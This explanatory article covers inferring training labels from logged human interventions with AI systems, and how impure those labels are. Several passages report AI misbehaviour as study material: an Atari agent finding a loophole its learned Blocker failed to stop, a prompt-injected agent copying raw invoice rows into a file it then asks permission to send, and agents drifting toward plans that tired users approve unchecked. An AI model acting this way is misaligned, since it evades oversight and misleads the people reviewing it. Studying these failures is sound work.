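# Inferring training labels from logged human interventions, and how impure those labels are

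## Why records of human interventions are used as training labels

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from examples that each pair an input, such as a camera image or the text of a command, with a label, such as "pedestrian" or "dangerous". Training adjusts the program until it can predict these labels, in the hope that it will then do the same for unlabelled inputs. The labels usually come from people who look at examples one at a time. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes that work as potentially lengthy and costly, which is why developers often write rules that generate labels automatically and accept that some will be wrong. Even in ordinary real-world datasets, roughly 5% of labels are incorrect, according to *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026).

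People who supervise AI systems produce data for training labels as part of their normal work. When a driver takes the wheel from a self-driving system, or a programmer refuses to let a coding agent run a command, the software logs the intervention. A developer can later apply a rule to the log, such as "whatever the car planned just before the driver took over was bad", and get a label without asking anyone to annotate anything. A label produced by such a rule is an inferred label.

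Records of human interventions are attractive partly because they cost almost nothing extra, since the supervision happens anyway. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, worked with production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai that automatically save the 30 seconds before and after every takeover. After filtering, they had 11,162 segments, about four million frames. Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026), who run a sandwich-making robot, point out in *ValueFormer* that a fleet of robots produces more failures than a person can review, while the operator's control station already records who is in control at each moment.

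Intervention records also provide examples from the situations where the current system is going wrong, because that is when the person steps in. A robot that has only copied human demonstrations makes small errors, and these carry it into situations that no demonstrator showed it. Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, treat getting examples from such situations as a main reason for learning from interventions. They also note a drawback: somebody has to watch constantly and react in time.

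Labels inferred from interventions have an obvious weakness. The guidelines in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* single out labels as high-risk when people generated them at their own discretion or when they are a proxy for the thing of interest, and these labels meet both criteria.

### Kinds of intervention

An intervention is any logged act by which a person stops, changes, replaces or objects to what an AI system did or proposed. The person is the operator, whether an employee, a driver, someone steering a robot remotely or an ordinary user. Four kinds matter most:

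- A flag marks something as wrong. A chat user presses the thumbs-down button under an answer.
- A denial refuses a proposed action. A programmer clicks "no" when a coding agent asks permission to delete a folder.
- A takeover is the assumption of control. A driver brakes because the car is drifting towards a parked van.
- A correction supplies a replacement. An office worker rewrites two sentences of an email that an assistant drafted.

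Robotics researchers often use "intervention" more narrowly. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, uses it only for an overseer who blocks actions or takes control, and calls scoring "evaluation". One event can also fit several categories, since a driver who takes over usually then drives the correct path. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording the takeover separately from the corrective action, because the takeover prevents harm, while the corrective action gives the system something to learn.

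The remaining possibility is silence, a moment or action on which the operator could have intervened but did not. For example, the driver keeps her hands in her lap through a junction. An approved permission request also counts as silence, because the programmer could have refused it. Most of any log is silence, and a rule that turns interventions into "bad" labels usually turns silence into "good" ones.

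### Purity, catch rate and false-alarm rate

Let F stand for a fault, the thing the label is meant to mark, and I for an intervention. What counts as a fault depends on the use. If a developer wants to detect dangerous commands, a programmer's denial of a harmless command that she would rather run herself is an intervention without a fault; if the developer wants to predict what users dislike, the same denial is correct evidence. Three probabilities then describe an operator and the resulting labels:

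- Purity, P(F|I), is the share of interventions that mark a real fault. (Silence has a purity as well, the share of silent cases that really were faultless.)
- The catch rate, P(I|F), is the share of real faults on which the operator intervenes.
- The false-alarm rate, P(I|not F), is the share of faultless actions on which the operator intervenes anyway.

An invented log of 1,000 actions shows how they relate.

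| | Operator intervenes | Operator stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty action | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Faultless action | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

This operator is good, with a catch rate of 80% (40 of 50 faults) and a false-alarm rate of 4% (38 of 950 faultless actions). Yet only 40 of her 78 interventions mark a fault, so the purity of the "fault" label is 51%. The other 38 interventions label good actions as faults, and the 10 faults she missed are labeled good. These 48 errors in 1,000 labels are close to the 5% found in ordinary datasets, but they are concentrated in the small class that the developer cares about.

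Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

$$P(F \mid I) = \frac{P(I \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(I \mid F)\,P(F) + P(I \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)}$$

Purity therefore depends on both the operator and how common faults are. Suppose the system improves until 10 actions in 1,000 are faulty, and the same operator watches it with the same care. She now catches 8 faults and raises about 40 false alarms, so purity drops to 17%. A developer who measured purity on last year's system cannot assume the figure applies to this year's.

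The raw number of interventions is equally unreliable. If the operator in the table tires and her catch rate halves, the log shows 58 interventions instead of 78, even though the system has not changed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, also warns that fewer interventions need not indicate improvement if failures are rising.

### Noise and selection

The wrong labels in the table are noise, because the operator could see every action and in 48 cases her response did not match the truth. Statisticians describe noise by the probability of each recorded label given each true class. For a log of interventions, those probabilities are the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and their complements. The two rates describe the noise fully only if errors depend on nothing except the true class, which is seldom the case for human errors. Ren and colleagues note that drivers sometimes take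 over when the car's plan was reasonable and sometimes take over late, and a late takeover leaves several seconds of bad driving logged without an intervention.

Selection concerns actions that could never have received a label. Suppose the agent in the table really took 5,000 actions that day and the operator was at her desk for 1,000 of them. The other 4,000 don't count as silence, because nobody could have intervened. Labeling them "good" invents data, and dropping them leaves a sample that may not resemble the whole, particularly if she watched only when the work looked risky. This is called the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core of the problem as data coming from the same decision system that one is trying to improve.

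Medicine supplies a stark example. Doctors confirm a certain group of heart conditions by an invasive test, and they test only the patients who worry them. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from a heart tracing which of the tested patients would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for a coin toss. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients. Among untested ones they scored 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance. (The untested have no diagnosis, so the researchers had to use serious heart events within 30 days as a stand-in.)

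Their explanation also applies to AI oversight. Doctors send a patient with a normal-looking tracing for the test only when something else, such as the symptoms, alarms them. Normal tracings are therefore associated with disease among tested patients, and the model wrongly learns that a normal tracing is a sign of disease. A reviewer who opens harmless-looking commands only after a colleague has complained would create the same pattern in a log. Even if every label in that log were true, a detector trained on it would learn something false about the commands nobody opened.

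### An early case: blocking catastrophes in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) was an early test of training a classifier on a person's interventions and then letting it replace the person. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, so it finds out that an action is catastrophic by taking it. The researchers wanted an agent that could learn without causing a single catastrophe.

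In their scheme, a person sits between the agent and the game. At each step she sees the state of the game, s, and the action the agent proposes, a. If the action is catastrophic, she blocks it, sends a safe action a* to the game and gives the agent a penalty r* in place of the normal reward. The software stores every pair (s, a) with a yes-or-no label for whether she blocked it. The researchers trained an image classifier, the "Blocker", on these labels. They set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, which meant more false alarms. The Blocker then replaced the person.

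Nothing in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, so the researchers chose what would count as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. An overseer could prevent each of these at the last moment, which removes much of the difficulty that a safety driver faces. Two of the researchers did the overseeing, for 4.5 hours per game with the game slowed down, and few operators will know more clearly what they are supposed to block.

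Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Under the scheme, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. A comparison agent, which received the penalties without the blocking, never stopped causing catastrophes. Tests in Pong suggested that agents forget: once an agent avoids an action, it gets no new evidence that the action is bad, and it eventually tries it again. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had earlier earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

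Oversight worked less well in Road Runner. By dying at the right moment, the agent can repeat part of the first level, where it scores more than on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, which was to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker's training data contained few similar examples and it failed to block the new behavior. Deaths rose almost to the level without oversight.

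The researchers then looked through the 20,000 frames of training data and found mistakes in the labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. With no oversight, it was 0.005. This is a single before-and-after comparison, and retraining alone might have changed which loopholes the agent found, but the effect is large for so little work. Labels from interventions can therefore need extra work after they are logged, and the researchers cleaned the Space Invaders labels by hand as well.

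The Space Invaders log showed selection bias. The agent starts on the left, and after a human blocked it a few times for shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so the log had almost no examples of shooting at them. The researchers estimated that waiting for such examples would take 70 hours of labelling, so they instead started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

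Their estimate of the labour involved is a simple product:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here C is the overseer's time, t_human the time she needs per observation, ρ the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N_cat the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, so C was about four and a half hours. ρ was low because the agent was incompetent and kept trying the forbidden move. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, ρ rose to around 100,000, at which the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges, and the estimated overseer time was a year or more.

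The scheme still saved work where it succeeded. In a short follow-up abstract, also titled *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) compared about 4 hours of labelling for Space Invaders with an estimated 125 hours to oversee the whole training run.

A carmaker whose customers already sit behind the wheel does not have to pay people to supervise its cars, which is much of the reason deployed systems have revived the approach. But the customers did not define what counts as a fault, and they are also thinking about other things. Even a professional safety driver can find it hard to notice trouble and react in time, as Saunders said in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020).

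### What a log can train

In the Atari scheme, blocking an action once produced a yes-or-no label, a safe replacement action and a penalty. Each can be used for a different kind of training.

The yes-or-no label trains a detector, a model that predicts faults or interventions. The Blocker was one, and Sa and colleagues built another for their sandwich robot. Labels from operators' takeovers raised that detector's average precision (a score from 0 to 1 for ranking real cases first) from 0.38 to 0.82. The test labels also came from takeovers, so the score measures agreement with operators rather than with an independent judgement of failure. Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes a version for autocomplete, in which a separate model predicts whether the programmer will accept a suggestion.

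The replacement action serves as a label for training a policy, the model that chooses what the system does. The simplest method is to train the policy to copy that action. In reconstructed traffic scenes, Ren and colleagues found that directly imitating the logged driving raised their model's success rate from 70.87% to 75.30%. When they adjusted the training targets to allow for late and needless takeovers, the rate reached 81.60%.

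The penalty is a reward signal, a number that reinforcement learning trains the system to increase. *UniIntervene++* (2026) separates reward-driven methods from those that mainly imitate corrections, even where both use the same takeovers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor releases versions of its coding model Composer to users and aggregates their responses into rewards. An impure label can do a different kind of harm here, because the system changes its behaviour to collect more of the reward. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this danger for approvals. A tired user approves a plan without checking it carefully because it reads fluently, training counts the approval as a success, and the agent drifts towards plans that are easy to approve without careful checking.

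## What to log so that an intervention can be interpreted

When a programmer stops a coding agent halfway through a task, the software logs the same act whether she spotted an error, preferred a different approach, was tired of waiting, or had changed her mind about what she wanted.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports why users interrupted Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, based on 500,000 interruptions that Claude sorted by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Users had received enough help to continue alone in 7%, wanted to take the next step themselves in another 7%, and changed the requirements in 5%. Even the largest group mixes the agent's errors with facts the user forgot to mention. These reasons are a model's guesses at people's motives, and privacy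 rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying sessions. Still, labeling every interruption as an agent mistake would clearly produce many false labels.

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* that people supervising web agents have similarly mixed motives. They asked 20 people to complete 20 tasks each with a browser agent. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and participants chose the other ten. The agent highlights each action it proposes, and the user can let it proceed, pause it or take over. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, has 400 trajectories (records of one task from start to finish) with 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps. The human figure is uncertain because the paper's averages per task imply only about 500.

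The participants described three motives:

- **Error correction.** The agent clicks the wrong thing or repeats a useless action, and the user breaks the loop.
- **Preference.** A user asks for toothpaste without naming a brand, then objects when she sees which one the agent is choosing.
- **Help with awkward pages.** The user deals with a dropdown menu or a captcha that the agent can't handle, or stops it early because a previous attempt went wrong.

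The researchers learned these motives from annotations and comments that participants gave after the tasks. The log itself records the action, who took it, the time and a snapshot of the page. The toothpaste case looks much like an error from those fields alone, so a log needs further fields to distinguish such cases from errors.

### The action, the actor and the time

The log should record both the action the system proposed and the action someone finally executed. A developer who has only the executed action cannot tell whether the operator accepted the system's plan or rewrote it, and one who has only the proposal has no correction to learn from. The two can differ even after an approval. Anthropic's *monitoring usage*, the documentation for Claude Code's activity logs, warns that the parameters logged at the decision may not match those logged after execution, because the approval step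 can rewrite the command. By default, the logs omit the command's text, so a company that has not turned on the detailed setting can see that someone rejected a shell command, but not which one.

The actor field separates human decisions from automatic ones. Claude Code logs every permission decision as "accept" or "reject", along with its source. The source can be a configured rule, a script, or one of four user actions: approving once, approving with "don't ask again", explicitly refusing, or closing the prompt without answering. Closing the prompt counts as a rejection, so a developer who reads only the accept-or-reject field will count a programmer who just wanted to dismiss the prompt as having refused the command.

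The actor field can be wrong. Anthropic notes that, until a recent version, Claude Code logged some technical failures of the permission prompt as user rejections, so old logs contain refusals that no person made. In sessions started by another program, every command that matches a saved "deny" rule also appears as a user rejection. A single decision can then produce hundreds of labels that look independent.

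Timestamps help show whether a user intervened out of impatience. Impatience is a likely reason if the agent had been running the same test for six minutes, but not if it had opened a file of passwords two seconds earlier. The log needs separate times for when the proposal appeared, when the operator responded and when control changed hands, because operators react with a delay and the fault usually precedes the logged act. Claude Code can also record how long each command waited for the user's permission. A long wait is ambiguous on its own, since the programmer may have been studying the command or away from the keyboard.

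### What the operator saw

An operator can only judge what she is shown. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this affects the logged decision. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by copying raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool and recipient are both allowed and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only the request cannot tell that the file contains raw invoice rows.

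The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer judged six malicious and six harmless requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The counts below come from the researchers, and the purity figures are calculated from them.

| What the reviewer saw | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Purity of denials | Purity of approvals | Median time |
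|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 84.4% | 62.5% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 85.0% | 67.5% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a log in time order | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 84.4% | 72.9% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 84.3% | 78.0% | 33.2 s |

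Reviewers who saw the full log approved 32.5% of malicious requests, compared with 55% for those who saw the short description. This difference is large, but it is a raw comparison between small groups of reviewers. Rearranging the same facts may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the evidence is weak. The adjusted reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The researchers did not preregister their analysis and call it exploratory.

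The interface mainly affected how accurate approvals were as labels. An approval was right 62.5% of the time under the barest prompt and 78% under the most helpful one. Denials were right about 84% of the time under every prompt, because reviewers with more information caught more attacks but also refused more harmless requests. A developer who redesigns the prompt and then pools old and new approvals is therefore mixing labels of different quality.

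These purities hold only for a log in which half of all requests are malicious. At one in 100, the same reviewers' denials would be only about 5% pure under any of the four interfaces. (They probably would not behave the same, since people who rarely meet an attack get used to approving.)

It is safest to log the prompt exactly as it appeared on screen, or a version number and enough data to rebuild it. Logging whether the reviewer opened further details is also useful. Claude Code's permission event has no field for what the prompt displayed.

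### The approval mode in force

A command that ran without an objection may have had a person's explicit consent, or it may have run under a setting that did not require approval. Claude Code has several such settings, called permission modes, and logs each switch between them. The accept-or-reject record does not identify which automatic rule allowed a command, so a developer has to combine it with the history of mode changes to tell whether anyone was asked to approve the command.

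Users also change approval modes as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over roughly the same range, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. If the log doesn't record the mode, commands that ran without a prompt can be mistaken for ones the user approved, and the higher interruption rate can be mistaken for a sign that the agent got worse.

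Guo and colleagues built a version of their web agent that prompts the user only when a model predicts that she would intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated the original, though only four people used both. The new version's logs would need an extra field for why the agent asked or did not ask. Otherwise the next model would learn from the steps where the previous one predicted an intervention, and would wrongly treat unprompted steps as accepted by the user.

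### Stated reasons

The obvious way to learn why someone intervened is to ask them, and Tesla did this on a very large scale. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. In spring 2026, Tesla began asking drivers to choose a reason code from a short menu whenever they took over. Tesla described this as a way to help improve the system in its release note, which Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* reproduces.

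Tesla's first menu offered preference, comfort, critical and other, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*. Drivers complained that they had no good way to report a wrong route, so Tesla replaced "other" with "navigation". By June the choices were navigation, parking, critical and other, according to Infobae's *Tesla te obliga a hablar* (2026). "Other" therefore covers different things in April and June, and preference is no longer a category. Anyone training on these codes would need every record to include the menu version.

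A well-chosen reason code can help engineers decide what to do with a takeover in a way no other field does. They can check the route planner if the code is "navigation," or consider adding the takeover to a set of safety failures if it is "critical." Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said parking problems are the main reason drivers take over, and Infobae connects this to a planned feature that copies an owner's parking habits.

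The codes also have drawbacks. An earlier version of the prompt disappeared after a few seconds, but the new one stayed until the driver picked a category or recorded a voice note. Electrek points out that it appeared just after a takeover, often when the driver most needs to watch the road. To get rid of it, some drivers tapped a random option, and others pressed the microphone button twice to send an empty recording. Tesla stopped the double press by requiring every recording to last at least three seconds.

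Even a cooperative driver could not always answer truthfully. In Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026), the writer says he sometimes takes over near home to back into his parking spot, because that makes charging easier. He would choose "preference", but he considered the result a false positive because he had no complaint about the driving. Takeovers like his may also be included in the parking total, which would then measure what drivers want as well as what the car does badly.

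Tesla removed the menu in version 15, in November 2026. By then, according to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026), many owners said they were so annoyed that they marked every takeover as "critical". This is anecdotal, and nobody outside Tesla knows how common it was, but it would distort the category that a safety team cares about most. With the same release, Tesla announced a 25-fold improvement in its "critical intervention rate". *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that the company has not defined a critical intervention or said what it is comparing against. Tesla has not said that the figure uses the menu. If it did, the takeovers that annoyed drivers mislabeled would have made the older version look worse than it was.

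For training data, optional questions about why a driver took over are usually preferable to compulsory ones. Some drivers won't answer, and those who do may be unusual, but a developer can see the gaps and allow for them. Compulsory questions hide the gaps by producing answers that only look real. A better design would have a dismiss button, an option for "nothing was wrong", and a delay until the car is parked. It could also ask about only a random fraction of takeovers, which would annoy people less and still allow an estimate of how common each reason is. Where a model or an annotator supplies the reason afterwards, as in Anthropic's study, it should be logged as a guess.

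### How control returned to the system

What happens after an intervention can be as informative as the intervention itself. A user who fixes one field in a form and lets the agent continue has probably solved a local problem. If she finishes the task herself, she may have lost confidence in the agent, or she may just have wanted to be the one to press "buy".

Guo and colleagues used this in grouping their participants. They defined an intervention event as an unbroken run of human steps and calculated four measures for each person:

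- Frequency is the number of events divided by all steps.
- Intensity is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps.
- Position is the average point in the task at which human steps occur, from near 0 at the start to 1 at the end.
- Handback rate is the share of events after which the agent takes at least one more step.

Suppose the agent takes steps 1 to 4 of a task, the user takes 5 and 6, the agent takes 7 to 9, and the user takes step 10. The user intervenes twice in ten steps, so the frequency is 0.2. The intensity is 3/7, or 0.43, and the position is the average of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, which is 0.7. The handback rate is 0.5 because the last intervention counts as a failure to hand back, even though no work remained. Also logging whether the task was complete would avoid this. Under the same definition, pausing the agent, looking around and letting it continue does not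 count as an intervention.

The researchers then sorted the participants by these measures, using a clustering algorithm set to find four groups. "Takeover" users intervene seldom and late, and tend to keep control. "Hands-on" users intervene often and pass control back and forth. "Collaborative" users step in earlier and briefly, and nearly always return control. "Hands-off" users rarely do anything. With only 20 people, the exact boundaries mean little, but the differences affect labels. Silence from a hands-on user suggests that she was content with a step, but a hands-off user tends to stay silent whether or not she is content.

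The researchers next trained models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. The reported accuracy gain of 61.4–63.4% is in percentage points. One model rose from 23.9% to 85.3%, and the other from 18.3% to 81.7%. But a program that always predicted "no intervention" would have matched the better model, because users did not intervene at 85.3% of the test steps. Before training, that model predicted interventions almost everywhere, and most of its gain came from learning to predict fewer. The published rates imply that after training it correctly predicted 8 of the 37 interventions in the test and raised 8 false alarms.

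The researchers left the hands-off group out of both the training and the test data, on the ground that it had no interventions to predict. For a fault detector there is a good argument for doing so. If a person never intervenes, her catch rate and false-alarm rate are both zero, and

$$P(\text{not } F \mid \text{silence}) = P(\text{not } F).$$

Her silence adds nothing to what the developer already knew about how often the agent is right. If 10% of the agent's steps are faulty, 10% of the "good" labels from her silence will be false.

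However, excluding users who never intervened makes the remaining data overstate how often people in general intervene, so a model trained on them will predict too many interventions for a hands-off user. It also selects people by the behavior the model is meant to predict. Some of the excluded users may have stayed silent because their agent did well, and removing them removes good examples of an agent that needed no help. Logging whether each task succeeded could partly distinguish these users from those who rarely intervene however the agent performs.

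### The eventual outcome

A programmer may approve an edit and undo it ten minutes later. If the log omits the reversal, anyone inferring labels from it will count the edit as good. The log is therefore more useful if it also records what followed each approved action, such as a failed test, a reversal or a complaint, and how long the software monitored for such events.

An outcome alone is not enough to identify its cause. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. The robot may have had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen a poor grip or moved too late, and only the sensor readings and commands can distinguish these causes. Denied actions usually have no outcome to record. Claude Code, for example, logs a result only for commands that ran.

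The log should also include failed attempts. Participants in CowCorpus had up to three tries at each task and chose which one to submit. If they tended to discard the messiest attempts, the dataset lacks some of the moments when people most needed to intervene.

### A sample record

The following invented record combines these fields for a coding agent.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Delete the folder "build" |
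| Executed action | None by the agent |
| Who decided | The programmer, by clicking "no" |
| Times | Prompt at 14:02:10, denial at 14:02:13 |
| What she saw | A one-line description, without the folder's contents |
| Approval mode | Ask before every command; automatic approval from 14:03:05 |
| Stated reason | None; she dismissed the question |
| Return of control | She deleted the subfolder "build/cache" herself; the agent resumed at 14:02:52 |
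| Outcome | The agent ran 14 more commands without prompts; all tests passed at 14:10 |

The record supports the label "this programmer refused this command after seeing this prompt", which a developer could use to train a model that predicts denials. It also supports the limited comparison that, in this situation, she chose to delete the subfolder rather than the whole folder. That could help train the agent's policy, though one person's choice is weak evidence of what other programmers would want.

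Her refusal does not support the label "deleting this folder is dangerous", because she answered within three seconds, without seeing the folder's contents or giving a reason, and the command never ran. The folder may have held something valuable, or she may only have wanted to save the time it would take to rebuild it.

The 14 later commands can't be labeled "approved" either, because nobody asked her about them. They may not even count as silence, since the record has no field for whether she was watching. The passing tests are evidence that the code still worked at 14:10, but they would not detect a command that had copied a password to another server.

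## Turning takeovers and silence into labels for each moment

A takeover is a single event in the log, but a detector or policy learns from individual moments, such as one frame of video and the robot's movement during it. A developer therefore has to decide which moments around the takeover were bad. The naive rule labels every moment under the operator's control as bad and every other moment as good.

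Suppose a sandwich-making robot loses its grip on a slice of tomato at 17 seconds. The operator takes over at 20 seconds, repairs the sandwich and hands back control at 28 seconds. The naive rule labels the three seconds of fumbling good and the eight seconds of skilled repair bad. Both mistakes recur at almost every takeover, so collecting more takeovers does not make them less frequent. A detector trained on these labels could score well just by recognizing how the arm moves when a person steers it. It would be useless as an alarm, because it would go off only after somebody had taken over.

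### How late operators react

Reaction times vary too much for any single correction to be right. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on drivers, found average takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Much of the research on takeovers measures this time from an alert that tells the driver to take over. An operator who gets no alert has to notice the fault first, and the log usually doesn't record when the fault began.

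Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. In 65.6% of the takeovers where drivers braked or steered, they began before the logged switch to manual control. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, so it matters much less than the delay in noticing the fault.

A bigger problem for inferring labels is that many takeovers had nothing to do with a fault in following the lane or the car ahead. The researchers kept 6,206 takeovers for their analysis and excluded the other 62%, which were turns, lane changes, stops that the system could not make, or cases with an unclear context. If a driver took over only to turn left, a "bad" label is wrong, and shifting it in time does not correct it.

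Danger also often peaks after the takeover. In 2,031 of the cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver took control. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. The frames after the takeover show a bad situation in which the driver is right to brake. Labeling them "bad" can help train a detector of dangerous situations, but a policy trained to avoid everything in them would learn not to brake.

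Wang and Zhou's analysis also suggests a way to estimate when a fault began without assuming a fixed delay. They fitted a model of human braking to 822 cases in which the driver kept following the same vehicle after taking over. For the period before takeovers, they used the model to simulate one second of human driving from the car's real position and speed, then compared the result with what the car did. The more the car's closing speed exceeded the simulated human's, the more likely a takeover was. They did not turn this comparison into labels, and it covers only one kind of fault, but the moment when the car and the simulated human diverge is a reasonable candidate for when the fault began.

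### ValueFormer: shift the label and leave out the doubtful part

Sa and colleagues use a simpler correction for their sandwich robot. They start the "bad" label 1.5 seconds before the takeover and leave out the 3.5 seconds before that, when the robot may already have gone wrong.

Their model, ValueFormer, has two outputs that need different labels. One is a failure alarm, which learns from a good-or-bad label. The other is a progress score between 0 and 1, called a value, which rises as the robot gets closer to a finished sandwich. A takeover puts a dip in the target for this score. For the takeover from 20 to 28 seconds, the rules give these labels:

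| Time | In control | Label for the alarm | Progress target multiplied by | Weight in training the progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 s | Robot | Good | 1 | Full |
| 15 to 18.5 s | Robot | None (left out) | Falls from 1 to 0.2 | Full |
| 18.5 to 20 s | Robot | Bad | 0.2 | Half |
| 20 to 23 s | Operator | Bad | 0.2 | Half |
| 23 to 24 s | Operator | Good | 0.2 | Half |
| 24 to 28 s | Operator | Good | Rises from 0.2 to 1 | Half |
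| After 28 s | Robot | Good | 1 | Full |

In a successful 73-second run, the progress target would normally be about 0.35 at 20 seconds. The takeover cuts it to 0.07, and it returns to the normal curve, at about 0.41, when the operator hands back control. The researchers give the operator's frames half weight because these show a person's actions instead of the robot's. They chose this weight by hand and did not test others.

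If the tomato slipped at 17 seconds, the rule ignores the first 1.5 seconds of fumbling and labels the rest bad. If it slipped at 12 seconds and the operator reacted slowly, three seconds of fumbling get a "good" label. If it slipped at 19.5 seconds and she reacted very quickly, one second of good work gets a "bad" label.

The researchers tested the labels on 134 runs with 333 takeovers, holding out 24 of the runs. One detector learned only from mistakes that people had marked by hand, and the other also learned from takeovers. The takeover labels raised average precision. With both detectors set to raise false alarms on 5% of frames, the takeover labels also raised the share of mistakes flagged before the operator reacted from 35% to 95%, and doubled the median warning time from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds. The exact timing does not seem to matter much, since all 48 versions trained with takeover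 labels, including some with a two-second shift and a longer run-up, beat all six trained without them.

The test labels also come from takeovers, as the researchers acknowledge, so a detector scores lower when it catches a fault the operator missed. The better detector also trained on up to 110 more runs recorded in the same way as the test runs, which may explain some of its advantage.

Sa and colleagues mention as a limitation that ValueFormer's predictions lag the true failure by several seconds, roughly half of the eight seconds of history it uses. This raises a question about the 1.5 seconds. If the same lag applies to mistakes it flags 2.4 seconds before the takeover, the typical fault began about six seconds before the operator stepped in. That is earlier than the part they leave out, so the first second or so of the fault would be labeled "good". The two figures may come from different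 runs, and the only way to find out when faults begin is to have people date a sample of them from the video.

The researchers also used ValueFormer's outputs to weight each recorded moment when they retrained the robot. A control version, which only gave extra weight to the operator's frames (intervention-weighted regression), completed 14 of 20 sandwiches. Two versions that used ValueFormer each completed 17 of 20. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45), and the researchers ran the versions in separate sessions. The control version also went back four times for an ingredient it had already placed, which neither ValueFormer version did. But the robot had not done this before retraining either, so ValueFormer may have prevented a problem that the simpler retraining introduced.

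Labels can spread forward in time as well as backward. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) presents a method that predicts where the robot would have gone if nobody had stepped in, and applies the operator's correction to the next L predicted steps. This assumes she would have made the same correction at each step. A larger L covers more of the dangerous situations ahead, but more of the labels will be wrong.

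### Expert Intervention Learning: silence means "good enough"

ValueFormer trains its alarm to treat every moment far from a takeover or a marked mistake as good. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues based a learning method on the same assumption, that no intervention means good behavior, in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), and extended it in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021).

They assume the operator has in mind a set of acceptable combinations of situation and action. While the robot stays inside this set, she does nothing, even if she would have acted differently herself. As soon as it leaves the set, she takes over and brings it back. Silence therefore means only that an action was good enough.

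The method learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and the robot always picks the action with the lowest cost. Each part of the log puts a constraint on Q:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a) &\le B && \text{while the operator is silent}\\
Q(s,a) &> B && \text{just before a takeover}\\
Q(s,a) &< Q(s,a') && \text{for the operator's action } a \text{ and every alternative } a'
\end{aligned}
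$$

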